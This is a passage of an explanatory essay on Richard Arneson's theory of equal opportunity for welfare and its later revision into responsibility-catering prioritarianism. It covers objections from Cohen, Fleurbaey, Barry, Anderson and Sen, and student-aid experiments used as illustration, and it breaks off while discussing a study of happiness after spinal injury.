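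The new standard, reasonable prudence, also handles a case that the old one could not. Suppose Jones became an adult with enough self-control to finish 70 per cent of the time, and then knowingly reduced that to 50 per cent by drinking. Compensating her by 8 seems right, since half of her shortfall is bad luck and half is her own doing, and reasonable prudence gives that result. The 1989 conditions don't allow it, because they require either that her options offset the whole inequality in ability, which takes 16, or that they be equivalent to Smith's, which means she gets nothing extra.

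Arneson thinks it may be unclear how much prudence we can fairly expect of someone. People are born with different amounts of willpower, and some work hard to acquire more. He thinks they should get credit for that work, but in an adult, inborn willpower is hard to separate from willpower gained through effort.

Suppose that when two people came of age, each had a 60 per cent chance of finishing the training, and so an expected welfare of 64. One spends years becoming more disciplined and raises her chance to 90 per cent, while the other makes no such effort. An official who judges what is reasonable by how people behave now will expect 90 per cent of her and 60 per cent of him, and will give him an extra 12 to bring him up to her 76. Her years of effort then leave her no better off than he is, and worse off if they were unpleasant. An official who knew their histories would ask whether he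 could have done what she did and, if so, would give him less.

Arneson offers a solution only for what he calls the simplest case, in which people differ only in native willpower. Equal opportunity then requires that everyone would have the same expected welfare if everyone made a good-faith effort to be prudent. Someone who tries as hard as others but gives in to temptation more often has a full claim under this standard. Because the standard judges effort instead of conduct, it works only if people can try equally hard whatever their native willpower. Rawls's doubts about rewarding effort apply here too, because native willpower may affect how hard people try.

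Cohen replies to Rawls that even if nobody can tell how much of a person's effort is to their credit, a society could still reward effort at some rate between 0 and 100 per cent. Not knowing how much of Jones's weakness is innate doesn't justify giving her either nothing or the full 16. An intermediate figure will be wrong for many individuals, but may be less wrong than either extreme. Some economists try to improve on a guess by comparing effort within groups of similarly placed people.

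The word "native" is also too narrow to cover everything that should count as given. Stanford University's overview notes that it seems wrong to hold young children responsible for playing when they should be working at school. If so, a young adult is not responsible for whatever lack of discipline results. Arneson's measure starts at the onset of adulthood, so it ought to treat the self-control people have at that point as part of their circumstances, whether it came from their genes or their parents. They can be held responsible only for what they do with it afterwards.

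### Opportunity and access

Cohen avoids the word "opportunity" because, in ordinary English, Jones does have the same opportunity as Smith. We would normally say that being weak and stupid does not reduce people's opportunities, though they may not use them well. Egalitarians still care about such shortfalls in personal capacity, because they make it harder to get valuable things. Cohen therefore speaks of "access". People have access to something they do not already possess only if they have both the opportunity and the capacity to obtain it. Cohen adds in a note that Arneson should have called his theory "equality of access to welfare".

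So far the disagreement is only about words, since Arneson covers ability with separate conditions and Cohen includes it in the definition of access. But Cohen also stipulates, in what he admits may be an unnatural use of the word, that people have access to anything they actually have. This makes a difference in cases like compulsory saving. A worker who could never have brought himself to save might retire on a pension because his employer deducted the contributions from his wages. Without the stipulation, he would count as having no access to the pension he draws every month.

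Under this stipulation, a society can therefore give people access to things simply by providing them, without having to improve anyone's judgement or willpower. But "access" then no longer distinguishes someone who was able to choose a thing from someone who merely received it. Anyone who thinks choosing is valuable in itself will want another way to record that difference.

Cohen's condition also sounds like a yes-or-no matter, but neither answer fits Jones's capacity to finish her training. He is more flexible about choice, which he thinks can be more or less genuine, depending on several things. People have a claim to redress to the extent that a disadvantage does not reflect a genuine choice. Cohen therefore needs no sharp line between genuine and non-genuine choices, and this is part of his reply to the worry that a theory based on choice must first settle the problem of free will.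 One thing that makes a choice more genuine is information. The more relevant information people had, the less cause for complaint they have now, and we need not decide exactly how much they must have known to have genuinely chosen their fate.

Suppose three students fail their first-year exams and leave. The first did not know that students may resit, the second had a booklet that explained the rules on page 40, and the third had discussed resits with a tutor. On Cohen's view their complaints grow weaker in that order, which seems right. The second case is the hard one because the student had the information in one sense, but whether he could have found it, understood it and acted on it depends on the same abilities that differ between people. Handing out booklets could therefore weaken students' complaints in theory without making them any more likely to resit.

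### Telling people about student aid, and filling in the form

How far information alone helps people is partly an empirical question, and research on American student aid gives some evidence. To get federal money for college, students must file a long form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid. *Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2012, for every nine students who received a Pell grant, the main federal grant for poorer students, one more would have received it but had not filed the form, even though the grant was on that student's decision tree.

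In an experiment published in 2012, Eric Bettinger, Bridget Terry Long and colleagues tested the effect of information separately from the effect of help. They randomly assigned low-income families who were having their taxes done at H&R Block offices to one of three groups. For one group, the tax preparer filled in much of the aid form from the tax return, asked the remaining questions, told the family how much aid to expect and offered to send the form off. Another group received a personal estimate of their aid and encouragement to file, but no help with the form. The control group received a general brochure.

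Among high-school seniors whose families got the help, 42 per cent enrolled in college, against 34 per cent in the control group. Over the next three years, 36 per cent completed two years of college, against 28 per cent. Families who got only the personal estimate did no better than the control group. In *The role of application assistance and information in college decisions* (2013), the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviewed findings on 8,506 students and judged that the trial met its standards "with reservations".

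The experiment fits Arneson's terms closely, though it was not designed to test a theory of justice and serves here only as an illustration. The law entitled all three groups to the same aid, so the experiment left the value of going to college unchanged and altered only the chance that a student would go. Knowing the amount of aid made no detectable difference to that chance, but help with the form raised it. The experiment does not show which ability the families were short of. The form may have been too hard for them, or they may have meant to fill it in and never got round to it. The experiment also does not show that the students who went to college had better lives as a result.

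Bird and colleagues later ran two randomized campaigns that reached more than 800,000 students by e-mail, text message and post. They varied the wording, timing and means of delivery, and offered some students one-to-one advice. No version affected whether students received aid or enrolled, either overall or in any subgroup. The researchers suggest that students may give less weight to messages from a national or state body than to those from a local organization they know, that the messages may have been too generic, or that students may by then have known more about the form. About 28 per cent of the scheduled text messages in the national campaign never arrived, mostly because phone companies' spam filters blocked them. The national campaign does not contradict the result from the tax offices, because nobody sat down with these students and filled in the form.

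Information does sometimes work, however. For *Connecting students with financial aid*, Bettinger, Lee and Long took a national sample of students already at less selective colleges and sent most of them a series of e-mails and letters in early 2017. In the 12,156 cases they analysed, the messages raised the share who filed the form that year by 3.3 percentage points. The effect on filing had disappeared a year later, but students who got the messages were still 2.3 points more likely to have stayed enrolled or graduated within two years. These students were already in college and many had filed the form before, so a reminder may be enough for someone who knows what to do and is able to do it.

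Offering advice is also different from giving it. J-PAL's *The effect of nudges on federal student aid take-up in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, describes a campaign that sent students twelve personalized text messages with reminders and an offer of individual help. Among community-college students, 12.3 per cent of those who got the messages took up help, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who did not. The rate was about twice as high, but about seven in eight of the students who got the messages still went without help. Someone who has to reply to a text message to get help must notice the offer, see the point of it and follow it up, which takes the same abilities as filling in the form. The families in the tax office did not have to seek help in this way, because they were already with someone who could fill in the form for them.

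## Luck after the choice, and why Arneson gave the view up

In 1989, Arneson claimed that once people have had equal opportunity for welfare in the extended sense, any remaining inequality comes from factors within each person's control. In his 1995 postscript, he called this claim "obviously false". Two people with equal prospects can both be as prudent as anyone could reasonably ask, and one can still end up far worse off through bad luck. He first distinguished two versions of the view to deal with this problem, then gave the view up over the next few years.

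### Lightning, and babies swapped at birth

Arneson imagines Smith and Jones standing side by side when a lightning bolt strikes Smith and misses Jones. Suppose that the most prudent course open to each of them has an even chance of leading to a life worth 90 or a life worth 30. (Lightning is much rarer than that, but even chances keep the arithmetic simple.) Each then has an expected welfare of

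0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60

Both take this course, and Jones ends up with 90 and Smith with 30. This difference does not matter under the 1989 definition, because a course's value is its average over possible outcomes, and their averages are equal.

The political philosopher Brian Barry suggested a more vivid case. Researchers in a very unequal class society discover that hospital nurses have secretly swapped babies at random just after birth for years. Suppose half the families are rich and give their children lives worth 90, while the other half are poor and give theirs lives worth 30. Every newborn then has an expected life worth 60 until the nurses have finished. Few people would conclude that the society had been just all along. Arneson calls it far from just, though more nearly just than the same society without the nurses.

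Barry's case does not apply directly to Arneson's measure, which compares people's prospects at the onset of adulthood, long after the swap. But Arneson says it would be easy to invent a similar story that does. For example, officials might secretly draw lots the day after each person's eighteenth birthday and steer people into good or bad careers accordingly.

### Equal prospects or equal results

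Arneson therefore distinguishes two standards. "True" equal opportunity, the version based on reasonable prudence, requires only that people's expected welfare be equal. "Strict" equal opportunity requires that reasonably prudent people would all actually reach the same level of welfare. Smith and Jones have true equal opportunity but not strict equal opportunity. To give them strict equal opportunity, society would have to prevent the lightning or make up for it afterwards, for instance by moving 30 units of welfare from Jones to Smith if that were possible.

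Barry's case counts against the true version, but it doesn't clearly support the strict one. With or without the nurses, equally prudent people end up with 90 or 30, so both societies fail the strict test, and that test gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who agrees with Arneson that the nurses make the society somewhat more just must think that equal chances are worth something even when the results are unequal.

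Gambles that people want to take are also a problem for the strict version. Suppose two friends with the same tastes and abilities can each have a life worth 60 for certain. They would rather play each other for high stakes in a game of pure chance, which will leave one with 90 and the other with 30. The excitement is worth another 5 to each, so they will end up with 95 and 35, an average of 65. Playing is then the most prudent choice, but it violates strict equal opportunity. Society could ban the game or make the winner return the winnings, but that would spoil something they both wanted. Arneson suggests that they may have had equal opportunity in the sense that matters, since they started out equal and agreed to the game with full information.

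This objection applies only to gambles that a prudent person might take. If the game were worth less than 60 on average, a prudent person would decline it, and strict equal opportunity depends only on what would happen if everyone were prudent. Someone who lost a foolish bet could therefore have had strict equal opportunity. It is odd that, under this standard, inequality is objectionable when it results from a sensible gamble but acceptable when it results from a foolish one.

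Arneson calls the choice between the two versions "a tricky matter" and does not settle it. In 1995 he withdrew a claim about what equal opportunity achieves. He still thought it was a plausible interpretation of equality, but he conceded that equality must compete with other values. Some people's genetic bad luck is so severe that nothing could fully compensate them. A society that tried to make everyone's prospects as equal as possible would spend all its resources on these few people, who would still be very badly off, and the average person's prospects would fall sharply. He also raised the possibility that justice does not require equality at all. He thought a plausible alternative was to promote everyone's well-being, with extra weight for people who are badly off and for people who are more deserving.

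### The motorcyclist

Arneson adopted this possibility as his own view because of a case from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Bert starts adult life with a fair share of opportunities. He rides a motorcycle at high speed along a deserted road for the thrill, without a helmet or accident insurance, although he admits the risk is excessive. He crashes and will soon be in a permanent vegetative state unless he has brain surgery, which costs $10,000 and would restore him to normal health.

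Equal opportunity for welfare gives Bert no claim to the surgery, because he had his fair share and was less prudent than anyone could reasonably expect. If other people also have only their fair shares, making them pay for him is unjust. The strict version doesn't help him either, because it guarantees equal results only to prudent people. In a later summary of his research, Arneson writes that Fleurbaey "knocked a decisive hole" in his views, and that his own theory had no answer, though some more qualified theories of equal opportunity might.

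Arneson's *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, which he wrote in 1995 or 1996 but did not publish until 2008, finds two "flagrant" errors in the 1989 view. The view is too unforgiving, and it compensates people for bad luck before adulthood but not after. Arneson assumes without argument that we should help Bert. Some people would call this charity, not justice. Arneson replies that the disagreement may be only about words, because by "distributive justice" he means whatever compensation for bad luck a society may properly enforce.

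Arneson argues that giving people with poor judgement a larger share at the start will not always rescue the view, because they may immediately gamble it away or have a serious accident. To protect them, society must sometimes restrict what they can do or help them after things have gone wrong. If it helps them afterwards, what it owes them is no longer settled when they come of age.

Arneson identifies several factors that affect the strength of Bert's claim and tests each by changing the story. The surgery does a great deal of good for little money, and the case for it weakens as the cost rises. Bert is young, so without help his life as a whole will go very badly; a grandfather who had already had an excellent life would have a weaker claim. The harm is also out of proportion to Bert's single lapse, but it would not be if he had crashed recklessly many times. His claim would be stronger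 if he had been injured while rescuing people from a burning building.

Bert's case shows that justice requires more than equal opportunity, but not that opportunities are unimportant. Arneson had already said that other values could outweigh equality, and concern for Bert might be one of them. He has a separate argument against treating opportunities as what fundamentally matters. If we could give a woman a valuable opportunity but knew that it would do no good to her or anyone else, he thinks we would have no duty to provide it. Some readers will disagree and say, for example, that a woman should have the right to vote even if she is certain never to use it. Arneson can answer that having wide freedom is itself part of a good life, but then the right does her some good, so this is not the kind of case he describes. His argument will not persuade anyone who thinks she should have the vote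 even if it does nothing for her life.

### Responsibility as a discount

In *Egalitarianism and the Undeserving Poor* (1997), Arneson proposed a replacement he called Fair Welfare Maximizing. By 1999, he was calling a closely related view "responsibility-catering prioritarianism". Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Arneson's version adds that, if someone is badly off, a benefit to them matters more the less responsible they are for their condition. Responsibility therefore weakens a person's claim to help, rather than removing it as it did under equal opportunity for welfare.

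Arneson takes account of how hard it is for people to behave well when he judges what they deserve. The conservative writer Charles Murray had contrasted a steady worker who loses his job when a plant closes with a healthy man who refuses to work, and thought it obvious that the worker deserved more. Arneson says we don't yet know this. If working came easily to the first man and would have been very hard for the second, the second might even be more deserving. This idea is behind reasonable prudence, which Arneson kept when he gave up equal opportunity.

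A simple formula for the moral value of a benefit is

V = b × p × d

where *b* is the size of the benefit in units of well-being, *p* is a weight that is larger for people who are worse off over their lives as a whole, and *d* is a weight for responsibility. Arneson gives no numbers, so let *p* be 90 divided by the person's level of well-being. A unit of benefit to someone at 30 then counts three times as much as a unit to someone at 90. Let *d* be 1 for people who are not responsible for their position and 0.5 for people who are responsible for being badly off. Arneson also holds that it is worse to take something from people who are well off if they are responsible for being so, so let *d* be 1.2 for them.

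The table applies these weights to Smith and Jones and to the two gamblers, leaving out the gamblers' excitement.

| | Level | *p* | *d* | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, struck by lightning | 30 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Jones, missed by lightning | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loser of the gamble | 30 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Winner of the gamble | 90 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose society can take one unit of well-being from the better-off person in each pair, but some of it is lost in the transfer. Taking it from Jones is worthwhile if more than a third reaches Smith, while taking it from the winning gambler is worthwhile only if more than four-fifths reaches the loser. If nothing were lost, society should keep transferring well-being from Jones to Smith until both had 60, but it should stop transferring between the gamblers when the winner had about 85 and the loser about 35. On these weights,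 the view corrects fully for the lightning and slightly for the gamble, so Arneson no longer has to choose between the true and strict versions.

It also implies that Bert should get his surgery. Suppose the operation would raise his life from 10 to 60. Over that range, the average value of *p* is about 3.2, so with *d* at 0.5 the benefit counts for 50 × 3.2 × 0.5 = 80. If a thousand taxpayers at level 90 each lose a hundredth of a unit to pay for it, their losses count for only 10.

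### What he recanted

In 1999, the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's critique of equal opportunity for welfare together with Arneson's reply, "Equality of Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted". Arneson welcomed the criticisms as a chance to rethink what egalitarian justice requires. He restated his original proposal as the claim that, insofar as justice requires equality of any sort, we should understand it as equality of opportunity. He could both defend and recant the view because equal opportunity could be the best interpretation of equality even if justice does not require equality.

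Arneson (1999), in *Egalitarianism and Responsibility*, compared equality with several rivals, including the views that everyone should have enough and that people should get what they deserve. He concluded that we should adopt prioritarianism, either alone or with extra weight for people who have acted more responsibly and deserve more.

He therefore gave up both equality and the focus on opportunity. Under the formula, Smith's claim is strong because a life worth 30 is a bad life, and it would be just as strong if Jones did not exist. The formula also uses the well-being people end up with, not the well-being they could have had. Arneson writes in his research summary that the basic currency of justice is outcomes and not "any sort of opportunities, capabilities, resources, or freedoms". He had also abandoned his original account of welfare as preference satisfaction.

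Arneson's concern with luck and responsibility did not commit him to equality. Arneson (1999) points out that one can think it bad if some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, and also bad if some are as well off as others through no merit of their own. Someone who holds both views may simply want people to get what they deserve, in which case equality would be desirable only between equally deserving people.

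### Anderson's objections

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, also published in 1999, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked the whole family of views that includes Arneson's and Cohen's, which she named "luck egalitarianism". In her view, the point of equality is to end oppression, so that people can live together as equals. Her alternative, "democratic equality", guarantees everyone real freedom throughout their adult lives to function as a human being and to take part in civil society and democratic politics.

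One of her objections is that luck egalitarians abandon people. If justice corrects only for misfortunes that nobody could have avoided, it allows people to become destitute after taking a risk and losing. This applies to Bert, but also to people who took a sensible risk. Suppose someone moves across the country for a promising job and the firm collapses within a month. A luck egalitarian who classes this as option luck has no reason of justice to help.

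Anderson also objects that luck egalitarians demean the people they do help. In a reply to her critics, Anderson (1999) explains that people who want compensation for lacking talent must show that they lack it and have not just chosen an easier life. Consider a warehouse worker on low pay. Until now, he and his neighbours could suppose that he cared more about free time than money. To be compensated, he has to convince an official that he could not have done better, and the payment then confirms this publicly. Compensation for being ugly or unpopular would be even more insulting, because the state would have to certify that other people find the recipient repulsive.

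These judgements also require intrusive investigations into how badly people's lives are going and how far they are to blame for it. Officials would in effect label the people they help as incompetent and the people they turn away as irresponsible. Greater tact would not solve the problem, because the theory itself makes help depend on what officials find out.

Anderson also denies that such insults are wrong only because of how they make people feel. She argues that racially segregated schools in the United States would have been wrong even if black students had been strong enough to suffer no psychological harm, because segregation branded those students as inferior. If she is right, it is not enough to count humiliation as one more loss of well-being.

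### Arneson's reply and her answer

Arneson concedes that Anderson makes good points against views he had defended. He defends only responsibility-catering prioritarianism against her. He argues that this view doesn't abandon people who took risks, because responsibility reduces their claims without cancelling them. He also denies that it rests on pity or envy, since it gives priority to people whose lives are going badly in absolute terms, however well others are doing. Anderson accepts that prioritarianism in itself expresses neither pity nor disrespect, but she objects to combining it with a test of responsibility.

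Arneson answers the objection about intrusive judgements by saying that his principle sets a goal and does not prescribe procedures. When officials cannot find out how responsible people are, or can do so only at great cost, as is usually the case, his principle supports using whatever rough rules best serve that goal. He allows that democratic equality might be a good way of pursuing it under favourable modern conditions. He thinks insult and stigma count against a policy because they make people's lives worse, but he would accept them if the policy did enough good.

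This answers much of the objection in practice, because an inexpensive, respectful policy will often do better than a detailed investigation. But whether the warehouse worker has to prove his incompetence then depends on what the investigation would cost and achieve. If officials could judge responsibility accurately and at little expense, Arneson's principle might require them to do so, and Anderson would still object.

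Arneson also argues that leaving responsibility out is a mistake. He imagines a park rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in a blizzard on an outing, experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored warnings and drank alcohol while crossing a treacherous slope. Each rescue would save the same number of lives and carry the same risk to the rescuers. The park is about to close, so the decision will not affect how future visitors behave. Arneson thinks the climbers and the tourists clearly have weaker claims than the children.

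Anderson agrees that the team should save the children, mainly because we have special responsibilities to children. She also thinks it reasonable to give people who kept the rules priority over people who abused them. But if there are enough rescuers, she thinks they must save everyone and fine the tourists afterwards. People can be held responsible in this way without losing the help they need. Bert, for example, could have his operation and then get a bill. Arneson's principle would also support saving everyone when there are enough rescuers, because the benefits are so large, so he and Anderson disagree more about the reasons than about what to do.

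Anderson and Arneson disagree more clearly about scarce organs. Anderson thinks doctors should decide who gets a transplant by how many years of life it will add, even if that means choosing an alcoholic over a patient who is not to blame for having hepatitis. Otherwise, she argues, the gravely ill would have to compete to show who had lived more virtuously. Under Arneson's principle, responsibility would count at least as a tie-breaker if doctors could judge it without excessive cost.

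Arneson criticizes democratic equality in turn. As he understands it, a tax that sets the interests of people just above the guaranteed level against those of people far above it is not a matter of justice. He also thinks the guarantee is too strict, because no amount of resources could bring some people up to that level. Anderson answers that both criticisms overstate her view. Large fortunes matter if they buy political influence, and she supports progressive taxation partly because people should bear roughly equal burdens. She treats the guarantee as an ideal that allows exceptions at the margins when someone's needs are extremely costly.

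Anderson regards Arneson's new view as "a substantial softening" and a moral advance, but objects that it does not specify how far people may sink. This gap is serious because nothing in the principle rules out a very low responsibility weight. In Bert's case, a weight of 0.5 made the operation worth 80 against a cost of 10. A weight of 0.05 would make it worth only 8, and society should then not provide it. Anderson's own limit is that people who keep the law should generally not sink so low that they can no longer stand as equals in society. This gives more guidance than Arneson's principle about whom to protect, though her allowance for very costly cases also leaves a good deal to judgement.

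She also endorses an argument by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that luck egalitarians cannot consistently maintain a sharp distinction between option luck and brute luck. The winner and the loser of the same responsible gamble differ only in brute luck, so a consistent luck egalitarian should compensate the loser.

### Egalitarianism without equality

Arneson has not returned to equal opportunity as a basic principle. Arneson (2018) distinguishes four interpretations of equality of opportunity, finds all of them open to challenge, and suggests that such norms are at best a means to other goals of justice. In *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* (2023), he defends what he calls welfare egalitarianism, which he identifies with prioritarianism. He accepts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that how one person's condition compares with another's does not matter in itself. He therefore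 sees nothing good in "levelling down", which means making better-off people worse off without benefiting anyone. By contrast, if Jones has 90 and Smith has 30, an egalitarian who values equality for its own sake must think it would be better in one respect for Jones to drop to 30.

Arneson still calls the view egalitarian because it always favours moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided that none is lost, the recipient does not overtake the giver and nobody else is affected. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. When some well-being would be lost, or when a better-off person would gain much more than a worse-off person would lose, the answer depends on the weights. Arneson's example is a pill that would either slightly relieve his own mild headache for a week or rid a neighbour of severe headaches for six months. The neighbour should have it, even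 though the neighbour's life is already going much better. Arneson has no formula for the weights and thinks that we can only look for ones that fit our considered judgements about many cases.

Prioritarians and egalitarians can agree about every choice when the outcomes are certain, but they may disagree when luck is involved. Suppose we can toss a coin either to decide which of Smith and Jones gets 90 and which gets 30, or to decide whether both get 90 or both get 30. Either way, each person has an even chance of 90 or 30. An egalitarian has a reason to prefer the second toss, because it cannot leave them unequal. A prioritarian who values each life separately has no reason to prefer either. For this prioritarian, the lightning that struck Smith and missed Jones matters only because it made Smith's life go badly.

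The 2023 essay defines prioritarianism only by how much well-being people have and how fairly it is distributed, whereas Arneson's research summary also gives weight to what people deserve. Opportunities still have a practical role. Arneson notes that institutions cannot hand out well-being directly, because most of what makes a life good depends on what people do for themselves. They can provide resources, liberties and opportunities, and he thinks the Scandinavian social democracies have used these to serve prioritarian aims tolerably well within their own borders.

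## Tiny Tim and the contented disabled person

The lightning bolt and the motorcycle crash are objections to ignoring what happens to people after they choose. Another objection is to using welfare as the measure, and it would apply even if luck never intervened. If welfare is the measure, Smith has a claim to his crutches because his life would go worse than Jones's without them. But some disabled people are as happy as anyone else, and most egalitarians would still want them to have crutches or a wheelchair.

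The argument runs as follows:

1. Some disabled people who lack a wheelchair have as much welfare as others, and equally good opportunities for it.
2. They still have a claim, on grounds of equality, to a wheelchair.
3. If equality were only a matter of welfare or of opportunity for welfare, they would have no such claim.

Equality is therefore not only a matter of welfare or opportunity for welfare. A defender of Arneson's measure has to show either that these people are worse off than they seem or that they have no claim of their own to a wheelchair.

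### Sen's version and Cohen's

Sen gave a version of this argument in his 1979 lecture. He imagined a disabled person who gets less extra utility than others from each unit of income, but has as much total utility as anyone else. This person might be cheerful by nature, have low aspirations, expect a reward in the afterlife, or accept his disability as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. Utilitarianism and Rawls's principle give him nothing extra, and neither does equality of welfare, because his welfare is no lower than other people's. If we still think society should pay to reduce his disability, none of these views explains why. Sen's explanation is that he lacks a "basic capability", here the ability to move about.

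Sen was criticizing measures of the welfare people actually have, so a defender of equal opportunity for welfare can answer some of his cases. Suppose a contented disabled man and his neighbour both have a welfare level of 80, but the man has found the one way of life in which his disability hardly matters. His other options would give him 30 or 10, while his neighbour's would give 60 or 40. The man has worse opportunities than his neighbour, although they are equally happy, so equal opportunity for welfare gives him a claim to assistance.

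Cohen designed his version to rule out this answer. He uses Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happy and, because of his fortunate disposition, also "need not do much to get a lot of" happiness. On the decision tree, a cheerful temperament raises the value of every course. If Tim's courses are worth 85, 65 and 45 without a wheelchair, and his neighbour's are worth 80, 60 and 40, then Arneson's measure gives the neighbour, but not Tim, a claim to more. Cohen thinks egalitarians would still want Tim to have a free wheelchair. They would want this before asking how miserable his disability made him, and they would not change their minds on learning that it didn't.

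A real Tim might not have such good opportunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes a worry about "welfare security". Even disabled people who live as well as others may need more effort or luck to do so, and they may have less to fall back on. A person who can enjoy both sunsets and symphonies is better protected against loss than one who can enjoy only symphonies. If Tim's happiness is precarious, a measure of expected welfare already rates his opportunities lower. But the argument needs only one person whose cheerfulness makes up for having less to fall back on, and such people surely exist.

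Tim is an awkward example for other reasons. He is a child, and Arneson's measure does not apply until adulthood. He is also poor, and in his 1995 postscript Arneson describes him as someone we may think entitled to compensation for his poverty as well as his disability. A happy paraplegic adult with an average income is a cleaner case, because it removes any sympathy we feel because Tim is a poor child. The argument stays the same, since Sen's contented person already fits this description and Cohen brings Tim in while discussing a man with paralysed legs.

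### Is disability only a sign of low welfare?

A defender of welfare can say that egalitarians offer wheelchairs without asking about happiness because asking would be expensive and the answer is usually predictable. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for wheelchairs that cost 2,000 each, and 100 of them are so happy that they have no claim on grounds of welfare. Interviewing every applicant to identify those 100 would cost 300 each, or 300,000 in total, and save only 200,000, so it is cheaper to give everyone a wheelchair without asking.

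Cohen says he finds this defence unpersuasive, as do Sen and Dworkin. He does not argue the point at length, but his example shows what is wrong with the defence. If a nurse already knows that Tim is happy, no one has to gather that information, so the defence gives no reason to treat him like a typical applicant. Yet few people would want the nurse to cross his name off the list.

Arneson had himself proposed a test of this kind in 1989. He thought governments might have to use resources as rough proxies for welfare, because they know so little about people's prospects. To find out whether we value resources only as proxies, he suggested considering cases in which we have good information about welfare and seeing whether it affects our judgement. Anyone who is indifferent to that information must value equality of resources in principle. We have such information in Tim's case, and it does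 not change the judgement of Cohen's egalitarians.

The defender could reply that we still feel Tim has a claim only out of habit. People who lack a wheelchair they need are usually worse off for it, so we may keep feeling this even when we have agreed to suppose that Tim is an exception. A different example casts some doubt on this reply. People without a comfortable chair are probably a little less happy than those with one, but if we learn that a man is perfectly content with a hard stool, we don't go on thinking that society should buy him an armchair. The defender would have to explain why habit preserves our sympathy for Tim but not for the man with the stool.

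### Reading welfare objectively

Arneson replies that Tim's life is not going as well as Tim thinks. He holds that some goods are important parts of a good human life, and that a person who lacks too many of them does not have a good life, however satisfied they are. Arneson says he should have made clear in 1989 that his conception of welfare was "objectivist", meaning that people's actual beliefs, desires and values do not determine how well off they are. He concludes that Tim's case bears only on how to interpret welfare and is not an objection to equal opportunity for welfare as such.

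The 1989 definition was objectivist in a limited sense, because it counted the preferences people would have after ideal deliberation, and people can be wrong about what those are. This helps if Tim makes light of his disability only because he has never considered what he could do with a wheelchair, but not if he still cares little about getting around after considering everything calmly and with full information. To say that he lacks something important even in that case, Arneson must hold that some things are good for people whether or not they would want them on reflection.

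Arneson had rejected that idea in 1989, when he was criticizing Sen. He asked what could make a capability valuable for a person who, after ideal deliberation, did not value it. An answer would require a "perfectionist" doctrine, an account of what is good for people that does not depend on their preferences, and Arneson thought no such doctrine was defensible, though he qualified this in a note. His reply about Tim still measures opportunities but changes what they are opportunities for, and so gives up a large part of his disagreement with Sen. It also does not answer Cohen's argument against the views Cohen was attacking. By welfare, Cohen meant either enjoyment or preference satisfaction, and he set objective theories aside because most philosophers would regard them as alternatives to a welfare theory.

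It is also unclear whether an objective account would entitle Tim to his wheelchair. Tim could have plenty of every good that Arneson later listed, including enjoyment and friendship. Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter argue that prominent forms of impairment are compatible in principle with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. Dan Brock, by contrast, thought that serious disabilities can cut people off from valuable activities and leave them less able to direct their own lives.

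Whether a list of goods implies that disabled people fare badly depends largely on how broadly it describes each good. Early versions of Martha Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she described the capability as being able to use the senses, which doesn't require having all of them. Philosophers sometimes put health on the list too, as Schroeder notes in *Health, Disability, and Well-Being*. Some of them think desire-based theories face a serious objection because they give health no value of its own. But a disabled person doesn't necessarily lack health, since many people who use wheelchairs are in good health.

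Suppose that mobility goes on the list. Arneson's measure still gives each life a single score, so other goods can make up for a lack of mobility. Imagine a judge with paralysed legs who scores 40 for her work, 35 for her marriage and friendships and 5 for mobility, while her neighbour scores 30, 25 and 25. Each has a total of 80. The judge isn't deceiving herself, and by an objective standard her life is going as well as her neighbour's. Most people who think that Tim should have a wheelchair will think that she should have one too. Arneson's reply covers someone who has only cheerfulness to set against a disability, but not the judge. To give her a claim, we would have to assess her mobility on its own rather than as part of a total.

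### When other people are more miserable

Cohen claims only that Tim's great happiness is not "as such decisive" against helping him. He imagines Tim surrounded by non-disabled people who are miserable and could be cured, and he accepts that their needs might come before Tim's need for a wheelchair.

This concession lets welfare decide who gets help, but Tim can have a real claim to a wheelchair even when someone else's claim is stronger. If a clinic can afford either a wheelchair for Tim, whose welfare level is 90, or treatment for a severely depressed neighbour, whose level is 20, it can treat the neighbour and still owe Tim a wheelchair when more money arrives. The concession shows that welfare matters to egalitarians, which Cohen already believes. It would damage his argument only if Tim had no claim whenever anyone else was less happy than he was.

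Arneson's later view, prioritarianism, can support giving Tim a wheelchair because it would do him some good. Suppose it would add 3 units to his life. With the weights used earlier, each unit counts for about 1 at Tim's level, so the wheelchair is worth about 3. A holiday that adds 3 units to the life of a non-disabled person at 60 is worth about 4.5, so it comes first if it costs the same as the wheelchair. Someone who finds that wrong, as Cohen's egalitarians presumably would, thinks Tim's claim depends on more than how much happier the wheelchair would make him.

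The concession leaves open how Cohen would weigh Tim's happiness against his lack of mobility. If a measure of advantage adds the two together, enough happiness will cancel the lack of mobility, and Tim will be in the same position as the judge. If the measure keeps them separate, it needs a rule for how miserable the neighbours must be before they get priority over Tim, and Cohen offers none.

### How happy disabled people are

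No survey could refute the argument, because one contented disabled person is enough to support it. Evidence about real people still matters, because the reply about proxies assumes that disability usually goes with low welfare.

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people with spinal cord injuries to rate their general happiness. On average, they put it at 4.41 out of 5 before the accident and 2.96 about a year after it. This is a large drop, though smaller than the researchers had expected, and the second figure is still above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Many people believe the study showed that people who are paralysed in accidents soon return to their old level of happiness, but Hiller (2023) points out in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* that it did not. The first figure relies on memory, which the accident may have affected, and one year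 is too short to show whether people eventually adapt.

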